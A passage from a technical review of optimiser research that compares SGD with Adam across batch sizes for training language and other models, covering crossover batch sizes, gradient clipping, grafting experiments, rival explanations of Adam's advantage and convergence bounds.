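As the batch size grows, SGD's perplexity more than doubles, while Adam's barely changes. The paper describes SGD as matching Adam at small batch sizes, but at 64 sequences SGD's perplexity was still 7% higher. In a later run four times as long, about 5.2 billion tokens, SGD did better than Adam with the same number of tokens per batch.

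Adam's best tuned learning rate rose fivefold between 64 and 1,024 sequences, close to the fourfold rise that the square-root rule prescribes. SGD's best rate, including the amplification by momentum, $\eta/(1-\gamma)$, was 25 at 64 sequences, 50 at 256 and only 10 at 1,024, whereas the linear rule prescribes a 16-fold rise over that range. SGD took a sixteenth as many steps at the largest batch as at the smallest, and it could not compensate by taking longer steps.

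### Slow convergence or failure

Srećković and colleagues trained a second set of models to separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. They used batches of 8 to 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens and trained each model for 2,500 to 160,000 steps, on at most about 5.2 billion tokens. They tried three learning rates for each optimiser and fixed the momentum constants at values that had worked well in the first sweep.

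At equal numbers of steps, the gap between Adam and SGD still widened as the batch grew, so a shortage of steps does not fully explain it. Adam made more progress per step with a larger batch and SGD did not, which agrees with the full-batch experiments.

At each batch size, though, the gap narrowed as training went on. With 16 sequences per batch, SGD overtook Adam in the longest run. With 128, it was still catching up. The researchers conclude that SGD still works at large batch sizes but is very slow, and that its critical batch size is close to one sequence. That is plausible, but they could not check it at the largest sizes. With 1,024 sequences per batch, the token limit allowed only about 2,500 steps, and these runs don't show how many SGD would need to catch up.

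They found the same pattern with a 250-million-parameter model and on FineWeb, another web-text dataset. They then trained two larger models with small batches, tuning the learning rate for both optimisers:

- a 410-million-parameter model on SlimPajama, with 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, for 500,000 steps (8.2 billion tokens)
- a 1-billion-parameter model on FineWeb, with 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, for 850,000 steps (13.9 billion tokens).

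SGD finished ahead in both. The runs took 1.5 and 5 days on one A100 GPU.

These are the largest runs in which SGD has beaten Adam on language at the same batch size, but Adam was probably not optimally tuned, because $\beta_2$ was 0.95 even though both batches held only 16,384 tokens. If 0.95 suits a batch of one million tokens, the half-life rule from the previous section gives about 0.9992 for these runs.

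### Plain SGD on one sequence at a time

Marek and colleagues adjusted $\beta_2$ and used SGD without momentum. On their 30-million-parameter model, they tuned SGD, Muon and Adafactor as thoroughly as Adam at every batch size. Adafactor is similar to Adam but saves memory by storing only row and column sums of the squared gradients for each weight matrix. All four optimisers reached similar losses at a batch size of one. As the batch grew, their losses rose and the differences between them widened.

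Adam's lead over plain SGD widens with batch size partly because plain SGD lacks momentum. A large-batch run has few steps, so each step has to be long, and long steps overshoot where the loss is steep. Momentum averages out the resulting oscillation. At a batch size of one, the steps are short and momentum has little to average out. Srećković and colleagues also found momentum crucial at the larger batch sizes, so a comparison with plain SGD exaggerates Adam's lead at those sizes.

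On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, plain SGD with one 2,048-token sequence per batch matched the untuned AdamW baseline with 512 sequences per batch. SGD took about 4.9 million steps and AdamW about 9,500. The researchers tried four learning rates for SGD. On the 124-million-parameter model, where they tuned the learning rate of every optimiser, SGD did slightly worse than AdamW.

In both cases, Adam with $\beta_2$ rescaled to suit the batch size did better than SGD at a batch size of one, though SGD came close.

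Earlier researchers may have missed how close SGD gets to Adam because they did not test small enough batches. The 2024 study of critical batch size found SGD much worse than Adam, and Marek and colleagues suspect this was because its smallest batch held 64 sequences.

### The crossover batch size

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues extended the comparison beyond language. They used text from FineWeb, images from ImageNet-21K, the human genome (2.7 billion DNA letters) and 250,000 drug-like molecules whose chemical properties the model had to predict. On each dataset they trained a Transformer and at least one other architecture. They kept the number of training examples fixed, tuned the learning rate and momentum at every batch size, and compared the final training losses.

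In most settings, SGD did better at small batch sizes and Adam at large ones. The researchers call the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD the crossover batch size. For a 50-million-parameter GPT trained on one billion tokens of text, SGD was ahead at 16 sequences of 256 tokens and Adam was 8% ahead at 1,024 sequences, so the crossover lies between about 4,000 and 262,000 tokens per batch.

For images it came much later. The table shows some of the results, with the difference as a share of Adam's loss.

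| Model | Data | Batch size | Lower loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, 50 million parameters | Text | 1,024 sequences | Adam | 8% |
| Gated convolutional network | Text | 1,024 sequences | Adam | 10% |
| GPT, 10 million parameters | Genome | 256 sequences | Adam | 11% |
| Graph Transformer | Molecules | 1,024 molecules | Adam | 20% |
| Vision Transformer | Images | 256 images | SGD | 12% |
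| ResNet50 | Images | 1,024 images | SGD | 13% |
| ConvNeXt | Images | 1,024 images | Adam | 16% |

ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are both convolutional networks, but with the same images and the same batch size, SGD performs better on one and Adam on the other. So neither the type of data nor the batch size alone determines which optimiser is better.

Two settings had no crossover in the range tested. On the genome, Adam was ahead at every batch size, even at one sequence of 1,024 letters. With ResNet50 on images, SGD was still ahead at 65,536 images per batch. That run covered the dataset four times in about 800 steps, so SGD can keep its lead even with a very large batch and few steps. The researchers' mathematical model, covered in a later section, allows for both exceptions.

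The ranking of other optimisers also depends on batch size. Dang and colleagues tuned five adaptive optimisers separately at each batch size on a language task. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but at 2 million it fell to third, behind Shampoo. SOAP and Shampoo both rescale the gradient of a whole weight matrix rather than of each weight separately.

### Tied averaging constants

The crossover on language may partly come from how Adam was tuned. To save compute, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues set $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ and tuned the shared value. With a small batch, Adam needs a long average of squared gradients, as the previous section described, but not an equally long average of the gradients themselves. Setting $\beta_1 = \beta_2$ forces both averages to be the same length.

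The researchers checked this on the 50-million-parameter GPT by tuning the two constants separately at batches of 1 and 16 sequences. Adam then roughly matched SGD, with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ at 16 sequences and 0.9999 at one. On this task, better tuning therefore removes SGD's lead at small batch sizes, while Adam still leads by a growing margin as batches get larger.

They consider Adam with $\beta_2$ close to 1 to be essentially SGD, so they take the tie to mean only that Adam has lost its adaptivity. This seems too strong. With $\beta_2 = 0.9999$ the denominator $\sqrt{v}$ changes slowly, but it still differs from weight to weight, so Adam still gives each weight its own step size. The average also covers only about 10,000 of the run's 3.9 million steps, so those step sizes have plenty of time to adjust.

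Adam won the genome comparison at a batch size of one even with its constants tied, which makes that result stronger. The researchers tested separate constants only on text, so how tying them affected the image results is unknown. SGD's 12–13% lead on images is large, and it is unclear whether better tuning of Adam would remove it.

### Clipping and the tuning of SGD

Srećković and colleagues clipped gradients, scaling down any batch gradient whose norm exceeded 1, as did Zhang, Islamov and colleagues. Clipping matters more for SGD, because Adam already divides out most changes in the gradient's overall size. In the runs by Srećković and colleagues, SGD without clipping did equally well at small batch sizes but diverged at large ones, so clipping narrowed the gap between SGD and Adam there.

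The gap can depend heavily on how SGD is set up. In the 130-million-parameter runs by Glentis and colleagues, also with 524,288 tokens per batch, SGD's loss was 5.07 and Adam's was 3.11. That gap of 1.96 compares with 0.81 for Srećković and colleagues, even though SGD had twice as many steps. The datasets and models differ, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but the SGD settings differed too. Glentis and colleagues fixed momentum at 0.9 and found that training diverged above a learning rate of 0.5. The best rate that Srećković and colleagues found was 10 on the same scale, perhaps because clipping kept the run stable. With more targeted clipping, Glentis and colleagues got SGD to within 0.13 of Adam, which the next section explains.

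The learning-rate grids are another source of error. For text and images, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues mostly tried powers of ten, so the best rate can fall between two grid points. Near the crossover, where the optimisers differ by only a few per cent, this could change which one appears ahead. The crossover point is therefore much less certain than the overall trend.

### The number of steps

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested how much the number of steps matters by training the Vision Transformer for 1, 4 and 16 passes over the data, with the batch size fixed at 1,024 or 4,096 images. The gap between Adam and SGD shrank towards zero with more training, whichever optimiser was ahead at first. So a ranking from a short run may be a poor guide to the ranking in a much longer one.

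But more steps do not always close the gap. The researchers also trained a 50-million-parameter GPT with Adam at a constant learning rate, saved checkpoints, and finished training from each one with either Adam or SGD while lowering the learning rate to zero. They did this with 80 passes over 10 million tokens of simple stories, and with a single pass over one billion tokens of web text. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 3,100 steps on the stories and 3,800 on the web text.

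On the stories, SGD was slower than Adam but eventually also got the training loss close to zero. On the web text, SGD stayed behind Adam when started from any of the checkpoints, including one 70% of the way through the run. So SGD's difficulty isn't confined to the start of training. With similar numbers of steps, it can catch up on a dataset that the model can memorise, but not on one that the model trains on only once. Language-model pretraining is much closer to the second case.

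### Weight decay and model size

Neither sweep used weight decay, although real pretraining runs with AdamW do. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues repeated some of their text and image runs with weight decay and saw the same shift towards Adam as the batch grew. Leaving out weight decay is unlikely to matter, because in experiments by Bergsma and colleagues, tuning it lowered the loss by about 0.03 at the largest batch size, far less than the 0.81 gap between SGD and Adam at 1,024 sequences.

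Model size is harder to rule out, because a sweep over batch sizes takes many runs. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found a crossover at batches of up to about one million tokens, with a GPT of 250 million parameters, still small by current standards, trained on 5 billion tokens. Above one billion parameters, each comparison covers only a single batch size. The runs described above used very small batches, and those of Glentis and colleagues used batches of one million tokens.

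The gap between SGD and Adam at large batch sizes does not seem to close as models grow. With ordinary SGD, the final loss exceeded Adam's by 63% at 130 million parameters, 49% at 350 million, 57% at 1 billion and 57% at 7 billion. The two larger models used twice the batch size of the two smaller ones, so these figures don't isolate the effect of model size.

### One GPU or thousands

Adam and SGD perform similarly with batches of a few thousand tokens, which suit a single GPU, so the choice between them depends mostly on memory. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, Adam's two running averages take about 10 GB in 32-bit precision, while plain SGD keeps no such averages.

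Adafactor is probably a better way to save optimiser memory than SGD. For a 2,048 by 8,192 weight matrix, it stores about 10,000 numbers, while Adam stores about 34 million. When Marek and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model at a batch size of one, Adafactor matched tuned AdamW and SGD was slightly worse. If memory is not a problem, Adam remains a safe choice, provided $\beta_2$ is raised to around 0.999 or 0.9999 to suit the small batch.

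Small batches are impractical for someone training on thousands of GPUs. SGD beat Adam on the 1-billion-parameter model with batches of 16,384 tokens. At that batch size, K2-Horizon's largest model would have needed about 920 million steps, which would take more than 14 years at half a second per step.

Every language experiment described here supports using Adam over ordinary SGD at the batch sizes that keep a large cluster busy, from a few million tokens upwards. SGD uses less memory, but with sharding this advantage matters little at that scale.

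## Why Adam gains more than SGD from a larger batch

A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy for both optimisers, but in the sweeps described above only Adam made much more progress per step. One reason is that Adam's steps grow automatically as the noise falls, whereas SGD needs a higher learning rate to benefit. Researchers disagree about what prevents SGD from using a higher learning rate, and about why this limit matters so much for language models.

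### The expected sign of a noisy gradient

The automatic growth is clearest in sign descent, the simplified stand-in for Adam. Compagnoni, Liu and colleagues analysed sign descent in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*, and Srećković and colleagues wrote out how the result depends on batch size.

Take one weight with a true gradient $G > 0$, and suppose that gradients from single examples follow a bell curve around $G$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The batch gradient then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. It has the right sign unless the noise pushes it below zero, so the probability of a right sign is

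$$p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{2}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \operatorname{erf}(x) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_0^x e^{-t^2}\,dt.$$

The error function, erf, rises from 0 at $x=0$ towards 1. A right sign counts as $+1$ and a wrong one as $-1$, so the expected sign is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1 = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{B}{2}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\right).$$

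On average, sign descent moves the weight in the right direction by $\eta$ times this value. SGD moves it by $\eta G$ on average, because the expected batch gradient is $G$ at every batch size.

The table gives the numbers for $G = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$. SGD's expected step is $0.01\,\eta$ in every row.

| Batch size, examples | Probability of the right sign | Expected sign | Adam's step, as a share of $\eta$ |
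|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 65,536 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Quadrupling the batch from 256 to 1,024 examples nearly doubles the expected sign, because erf is almost linear near zero, so progress grows as $\sqrt{B}$. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 adds only about a quarter, because the sign is already right nine times out of ten at 16,384. The Adam column, which uses Balles and Hennig's formula from the first section, follows much the same curve.

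Srećković and colleagues illustrated the prediction on a simple quadratic loss with 100 weights. Early in training, SGD's loss fell equally fast at every noise level, while sign descent's loss fell more slowly when there was more noise.

### Why SGD's learning rate matters

This comparison holds the learning rate fixed, which nobody tuning SGD would do. Compagnoni and colleagues also calculated how fast the loss falls and where it levels off, for losses whose curvature never drops below some positive value. While noise dominates, their results depend on the learning rate, the noise and the batch size as follows, leaving out constants:

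| | Speed per step | Level at which the loss settles |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | $\eta$ | $\eta\,\sigma^2/B$ |
| Sign descent | $\eta\sqrt{B}/\sigma$ | $\eta\,\sigma/\sqrt{B}$ |

Suppose the batch size grows fourfold. At an unchanged learning rate, sign descent becomes twice as fast and its final loss halves. SGD gets no faster, but its final loss falls to a quarter, so it can use a higher learning rate. Raising the learning rate fourfold for SGD (the linear scaling rule) and twofold for sign descent (the square-root rule) returns both final losses to their old levels, and both optimisers then make four times as much progress per step as they did with the smaller batch. As long as both rules hold, neither optimiser gains more than the other.

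Adam gains more once SGD can no longer raise its learning rate as much as its scaling rule requires. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent diverges if the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. When SGD has reached that limit, doubling the batch at a fixed token budget halves the number of steps without making them longer, so weights with low curvature move only about half as far. In the sweep by Srećković and colleagues, SGD's best learning rate doubled at first and then fell as the batch grew 16-fold, which is consistent with such a limit. Sign descent also overshoots if its steps are too long, but it needs smaller increases in learning rate as the batch grows.

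The erf calculation therefore explains only part of the gap. It does not explain why SGD reaches its ceiling so early on language models, or why a low ceiling is so harmful there.

### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

The oldest of the rival explanations is heavy-tailed gradient noise, which Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues found in BERT. In ResNet50, an image classifier that SGD trains well, the size of the noise varied little from batch to batch. When the researchers swapped the data to find the source, a Transformer produced heavy-tailed noise even on random Gaussian inputs, while the same network without its attention modules produced it only on Wikipedia text. Both the architecture and the data can therefore cause heavy tails.

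A one-line example shows why this could ruin SGD. On the loss $\tfrac12 x^2$ with gradient noise $\xi$, an SGD step gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}^2] \ge \eta^2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi^2].$$

If the noise has infinite variance, SGD's expected squared error is infinite after one step at any fixed learning rate. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SGD with gradient clipping still converges, and that no algorithm can improve on its rate in the worst case.

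Their own experiments suggested that Adam's advantage depends on treating weights individually, not only on limiting the damage from an occasional huge gradient. Clipping the length of the whole gradient, which is enough for the theorem, made SGD faster on BERT but left it far behind Adam. On a small Transformer-XL, clipping each weight's gradient separately brought SGD close to Adam.

The full-batch experiments by Kunstner, Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence against the explanation because Adam kept its lead without any sampling noise, as *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023) points out.

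Robustness to extreme gradients cannot explain why Adam's lead over SGD grows with batch size, because it should help Adam most at small batch sizes, where that lead is smallest. Sign descent does tolerate extreme gradients well. When Compagnoni and colleagues replaced bell-shaped noise with a heavy-tailed distribution of infinite variance, sign descent's expected progress at low signal-to-noise ratios fell by only about 11%.

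### Rare tokens

In a language model's output layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own row of weights. Let $h$ be the layer's input at some position, and $p_j$ the probability that the model gives to token $j$. The gradient for row $j$ is $(p_j - 1)\,h$ if $j$ is the next token and $p_j\,h$ if it is not. A token that makes up 1% of the text produces the first, large gradient at 1% of positions. One that makes up 0.001% produces it a thousand times less often, so while the model still predicts both badly, its averaged gradient is roughly a thousand times smaller. SGD therefore learns the rarer token much more slowly, while sign descent moves both rows at the same speed.

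Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, argued that this imbalance is a key reason Adam does so much better than gradient descent on text. Under gradient descent, the loss fell more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones, while Adam and sign-based methods were less sensitive to word frequency. They reproduced the effect in image classifiers and linear models with imbalanced classes. They also proved that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, gradient descent is slow on rare classes and sign descent is not.

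Srećković and colleagues checked whether this still held when SGD did well. They sorted the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency and tracked the perplexity of each. With 1,024 sequences per batch, SGD trailed Adam in every group, and the gap was largest on the rarest tokens. With 64 sequences, SGD did no worse relative to Adam on rare tokens than on common ones, although the token frequencies were just as imbalanced.

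The two results are compatible if SGD is already at the highest learning rate it can use. With 64 sequences per batch, SGD takes 16 times as many steps on the same text as it does with 1,024, which gives slow-moving rows time to learn. It would need a much higher learning rate at 1,024 to make up for the lost steps. On this reading, rare tokens explain which parts of the model suffer from a large batch, but not why the learning rate cannot rise.

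Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested whether the gap between Adam and SGD requires class imbalance. Their GPT model for the human genome processed one letter at a time, so its vocabulary had five symbols: the four DNA letters, in nearly equal proportions, and N for unsequenced positions. At 256 sequences per batch, SGD's final loss was still about 11% higher than Adam's. Grouping the letters into longer units produced vocabularies of 257 and 4,097 symbols with a heavy-tailed distribution, and Adam still outperformed SGD. The gap on molecules in the previous section is further evidence that imbalance is not required, because predicting a chemical property involves no classes.

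Imbalance doesn't guarantee a large gap either. The same researchers reproduced an earlier result in which a Vision Transformer trained on a deliberately imbalanced subset of ImageNet reached a training loss 0.183 lower with Adam than with SGD. They then modernised the network by changing its activation function and replacing its first linear layer with convolutions, and they clipped the gradients. Adam's lead shrank to 0.012, and SGD had the lower loss for most of the run. They made these changes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

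### Curvature that differs between blocks

Another explanation concerns curvature. *Why Transformers Need Adam* (2024) links the gap to differences between blocks of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Yushun Zhang's *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (2026), which summarises a doctoral thesis that builds on that paper, describes how the Hessian becomes nearly block-diagonal as training proceeds. Weights then interact strongly within a block and hardly at all across blocks. For most weight matrices, each block corresponds to one row, but for the query and key matrices in attention, each corresponds to one attention head. The blocks' curvatures are fairly similar in convolutional image networks but very different in Transformers, where SGD still has to use the same learning rate for every block.

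The theorem that supports this explanation compares condition numbers, that is, ratios of largest to smallest curvature. Let $\kappa$ be the condition number of the whole Hessian and $\kappa_l$ that of block $l$. On a block-diagonal quadratic loss, a simplified Adam multiplies the remaining error at each step by at most

$$\max_l\left(1-\frac{1}{r\,\kappa_l}\right),$$

where the constant $r$ depends on the starting point. Gradient descent, on some such problems, multiplies it by at least $\left(1-\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\right)^2$ at any learning rate. Adam's speed therefore depends on how uneven the curvature is inside the worst block. Gradient descent also has to cope with the differences between blocks.

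In Yushun Zhang's example, $\kappa$ is 5,000 and each block's condition number is about 1. In at least two thirds of 1,000 random trials, $r$ was at most 1,000. Zhang compares $r\kappa_l = 1{,}000$ with $\kappa = 5{,}000$ and concludes that Adam could be five times as fast as gradient descent. But at $r = 1{,}000$, the full formulas guarantee only that Adam is 1.25 times as fast, because Adam removes at least 0.10% of the error per step and gradient descent removes at most 0.08%. The difference would be larger for smaller values of $r$.

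This version of Adam has no momentum and computes its step sizes once, from the first gradient. The theorem also leaves out gradient noise, so it describes the large-batch limit and says nothing about how the gap changes on the way there. The noisy quadratic model from the section on critical batch size suggests an answer: rescaling the gradient speeds up the slow weights but magnifies their noise, so it pays off fully only when the batch is large. (Convergence bounds based on the curvature of each coordinate make a related argument, which a later section covers.)

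Srećković and colleagues added batch size as a variable to a quadratic test problem of this kind. The problem had nine weights, with three curvatures close to 1, three close to 100 and three close to 5,000. In one version, each block contained similar curvatures, so the blocks differed greatly. In the other, each block contained one curvature of each size. Adam improved with larger batches in both versions, though much more when the blocks differed, while SGD did not improve in either.

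The explanation has other limits. SGD beat Adam on the Vision Transformer in the previous section, even though that model mixes the same kinds of components as a language model. Yushun Zhang notes that nobody has verified whether convolutional networks have a near-block-diagonal Hessian, so it remains unclear why Adam has no advantage on them.

The explanations based on uneven curvature and rare tokens partly overlap. In a small Transformer that Zhang trained on imbalanced data with 256 tokens, each token had its own Hessian block in the embedding layer, and the size of the block was related to the token's frequency. The output layer's blocks were similar to one another at first but developed the same pattern during training.

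### Which parts of a network favour Adam

Attention probably does not explain why Adam's lead is so large on Transformers. The lead was slightly larger on the gated convolutional network from the previous section, which is the same 50-million-parameter GPT with every attention layer replaced.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also trained some layers of the original GPT with Adam and the rest with SGD, using batches of 1,024 sequences and tuning the learning rate and momentum for each combination.

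| Layers trained with Adam | Training loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output head | 3.780 | 69% |
| Normalisation and output head | 3.737 | 83% |
| Normalisation, output head and embedding | 3.719 | 88% |
| All | 3.683 | 100% |

Using Adam for only the output head, the layer with one row of weights per token, closes more than two thirds of the gap. This fits the rare-token explanation, at least for text. Normalisation layers, which keep the scale of the network's internal signals steady, matter little by themselves. The remaining 12% comes from the attention and feed-forward layers, or from their interactions with the rest of the network.

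Design details can also reverse the ranking on a fixed dataset. The researchers started with ResNet50 on ImageNet-21K and added three features of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, one after another. The first normalises each image separately instead of across the batch (LayerNorm). The second replaces the ReLU activation function with a smoother function, GeLU. The third applies a separate filter to each channel (depthwise convolution). All runs made one pass over the data with 1,024 images per batch.

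| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | Lead, as a share of Adam's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | SGD, 13.0% |
| With LayerNorm | 7.725 | 7.162 | SGD, 7.3% |
| With LayerNorm and GeLU | 6.275 | 6.306 | Adam, 0.5% |
| With all three changes | 6.071 | 6.791 | Adam, 11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | Adam, 15.5% |

From the first row to the fourth, Adam's loss fell by only 0.06 while SGD's rose by 1.45. The ranking changed mainly because SGD got worse, and SGD on the unmodified ResNet50 has the lowest loss in the table. Adam's main advantage here seems to be that it still works on designs that SGD handles badly. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains the gap, and their counterexamples support this for the explanations considered so far.

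### Grafting one optimiser's direction onto another's step length

Srećković and colleagues looked at SGD's updates themselves to find out what goes wrong at large batch. Grafting is a technique that takes the direction of the update from one optimiser and its length from another. With Adam's direction and SGD's length, for instance, the update is

$$\|\Delta_{\text{SGD}}\|\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{Adam}}}{\|\Delta_{\text{Adam}}\|}.$$

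They trained their 160-million-parameter model with each optimiser's update direction combined with the other's update length, using batches of 1,024 sequences (524,288 tokens) and tuning the learning rate for each combination. Adam's direction with SGD's length performed about as well as Adam, while SGD's direction with Adam's length performed about as badly as SGD. They conclude that SGD's main problem at large batch sizes is the direction of its updates.

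Measurements during training agreed with this. At the large batch size, SGD's updates were poorly aligned with the downhill direction and pointed along steeply curved directions, so the predicted change in loss was small or even positive. At 64 sequences per batch, SGD's measurements closely matched Adam's.

The researchers also tried to correct the direction by capping the 10% of entries with the largest momentum at each step. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, and capping 5% or 20% worked about equally well. The largest entries were most common in the normalisation layers but occurred throughout the network. Clipping the length of the whole gradient cannot correct its direction, because it scales every entry by the same factor.

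### SGD with a learning rate of 300

Glentis and colleagues emphasise step size. As the first section described, they found that Adam multiplies the averaged gradient by a factor 100 to 10,000 times larger than SGD does. So SGD moved the weights of their 130-million-parameter model only 34 units from where they started, while Adam moved them 1,300.

Large batches make the shortage worse, because the gradient shrinks as the noise averages out. The measured ratio of the weights' length to the gradient's length averaged 5,900 with 64 sequences of 256 tokens per batch, 23,000 with 2,048 sequences and 58,000 with 65,536. If the gradients had consisted entirely of independent noise, the ratio would have risen 32-fold over that range, but it rose only about tenfold.

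A large-batch run needs longer steps. Adam's denominator shrinks along with the gradient, which provides part of the increase. With SGD, the whole increase has to come from the learning rate, but training diverged when the learning rate was above 0.5.

Glentis and colleagues traced this ceiling to two gradient problems and added a clipping rule for each. The gradients of whole layers spiked, especially early in training. In the output layer, the rows for frequent tokens received far larger gradients than the other rows, and this imbalance increased with batch size.

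The rule for layers limits the update $\eta m_\ell$, where $m_\ell$ is the momentum of layer $\ell$:

$$\Delta_\ell = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\operatorname{RMS}(\eta m_\ell)}\right)\eta\, m_\ell.$$

RMS is the root mean square of the entries, so no layer's weights can move by more than $\tau$ in this average sense. In the output layer, a second rule acts first. It shortens the momentum of any token's row to length $\delta$ if it is longer:

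$$\tilde m_j = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\delta}{\|m_j\|_2}\right) m_j.$$

For their 7-billion-parameter model, $\tau$ was 0.0001, $\delta$ was 0.001 and the learning rate was 300. They trained it on 100 billion tokens with about 1 million tokens per batch. Ordinary SGD reached a validation loss of 3.48, clipped SGD 2.26 and Adam 2.21. Clipping thus reduced the gap between SGD and Adam from 57% of Adam's loss to 2.3%. On eight downstream tasks, average accuracy was 31.9% for ordinary SGD, 55.2% for clipped SGD and 57.6% for Adam.

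The remaining gap of 0.05 still matters to a developer. If loss falls with the 0.28th power of the number of tokens, as in the fit by Bergsma and colleagues, closing the gap would take at least 8% more tokens, and considerably more if training cannot remove part of the loss.

SGD needs both rules. On the 130-million-parameter model, the layer rule alone gave a loss of 5.06, and training diverged at a learning rate of 1. The token rule alone allowed a learning rate of 1 and gave a loss of 4.52. With both rules, a learning rate of 100 worked and the loss was 3.24, against 3.11 for Adam. The result was nearly the same across four random seeds. It also held when the same model was trained on 52 billion tokens instead of 2.6 billion, where clipped SGD finished 1.4% behind Adam and ordinary SGD finished 19% behind.

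Ordinary SGD may be a somewhat weak baseline here because of its settings, discussed in the previous section, but that wouldn't affect the comparison between clipped SGD and Adam.

### Whether clipped SGD is still non-adaptive

An adaptive optimiser in the usual sense sets each weight's step size from that weight's past gradients. Clipped SGD doesn't, because it has a single learning rate and constant clipping thresholds, and stores only the momentum. For 98% of the training period, it clipped fewer than 100 of the 32,000 token rows, and most of the time it clipped no layers.

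Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues use "adaptive" more broadly, for any method whose step size depends on the gradients it observes, which includes clipping. They also show that for any settings of RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without momentum, some rule that clips each weight's gradient separately has step sizes within a factor of two of RMSprop's. However, that rule needs thresholds that follow each weight's past gradients, while Glentis and colleagues use constant thresholds.

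Clipped SGD is therefore best seen as SGD with a small adaptive part. It clips only a few rows, those of the tokens with the largest gradients. These tokens are mostly very common, so they probably account for a large share of the text. When the token rule clips a row, the length of the row's update no longer depends on the size of its gradient, much as in Adam. The rule also acts in the output head, the layer where Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that Adam matters most. The experiment shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can get close to Adam's loss without a separate step size for every weight, but not that SGD can do so without any correction for uneven gradients.

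### Whether the two findings conflict

The grafting and clipping results seem at first to conflict. Taking longer steps in SGD's direction failed in the grafting test, but clipped SGD takes much longer steps than ordinary SGD and almost matches Adam.

Part of the disagreement is about wording, because "Adam has a better direction" and "Adam has higher effective learning rates for most weights" can describe the same update. Adam's effective learning rate differs from weight to weight, which gives its update a different direction from SGD's. In the earlier example with gradients of 1 and 0.001, SGD's update points almost entirely along the first weight, while Adam's first update points equally along both.

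A few very large gradient entries could explain much of the rest. When SGD takes a long step, most of its length falls on the weights with the largest gradients, such as the rows of frequent tokens. If those rows become unstable, the whole network needs a lower learning rate, and tuning the grafted update cannot avoid this. Clipping shortens the updates only for the rows and layers that cause the instability, so the learning rate for all the others can rise from 0.5 to 100.

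One observation by Glentis and colleagues doesn't fit so neatly. After the unstable early phase, clipping barely changed the direction of their updates. So for most of the run, long steps close to SGD's own direction worked well. Perhaps clipping matters mainly in the early phase, by keeping the weights out of regions where later gradients would be badly uneven. The two teams also used different data and momentum constants, and the grafted runs had about half as many steps as the clipped runs on the 130-million-parameter model.

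Grafting Adam's step length onto the direction of clipped SGD would be a direct test. If the combination trained well, a small number of rows and layers would be causing SGD's trouble at large batch sizes. If it trained poorly, the way Adam divides its step among all the other weights would have to matter too.

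## What general convergence proofs say about Adam and batch size

A convergence theorem sets an upper limit on how far an optimiser can be from the target after $T$ steps. If the loss is convex, meaning that it has no valleys other than the lowest one, the limit usually applies to the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. A language model's loss isn't convex, and theorems for non-convex losses limit the size of the gradient instead. A small gradient only means that the loss is nearly flat around the current weights.

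The limit holds for every problem that meets the theorem's assumptions, including the worst one, so an optimiser with a lower limit can still be slower on a particular problem. Liu, Pan and Zhang (2024) point out in *AdaGrad under Anisotropic Smoothness* that researchers commonly compare optimisers by these limits, although doing so compares only their worst cases.

### AdaGrad's guarantee for sparse gradients

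Duchi, Hazan and Singer proved the classic guarantee for an adaptive method in their 2011 AdaGrad paper. It bounds the regret $R_T$, which is the total loss over $T$ steps minus the total loss of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. If every step uses fresh random examples, $R_T/T$ also bounds the expected loss gap of the averaged weights.

For convex losses and weights confined to a fixed region, AdaGrad with a suitable learning rate satisfies

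$$R_T \le \sqrt2\, D_\infty \sum_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{t,i}^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, and $D_\infty$ is the farthest any single weight can move within the region. The corresponding limit for SGD with the best constant learning rate is $D_2\sqrt{\sum_i\sum_t g_{t,i}^2}$, where $D_2$ is the largest Euclidean distance between two points in the region.

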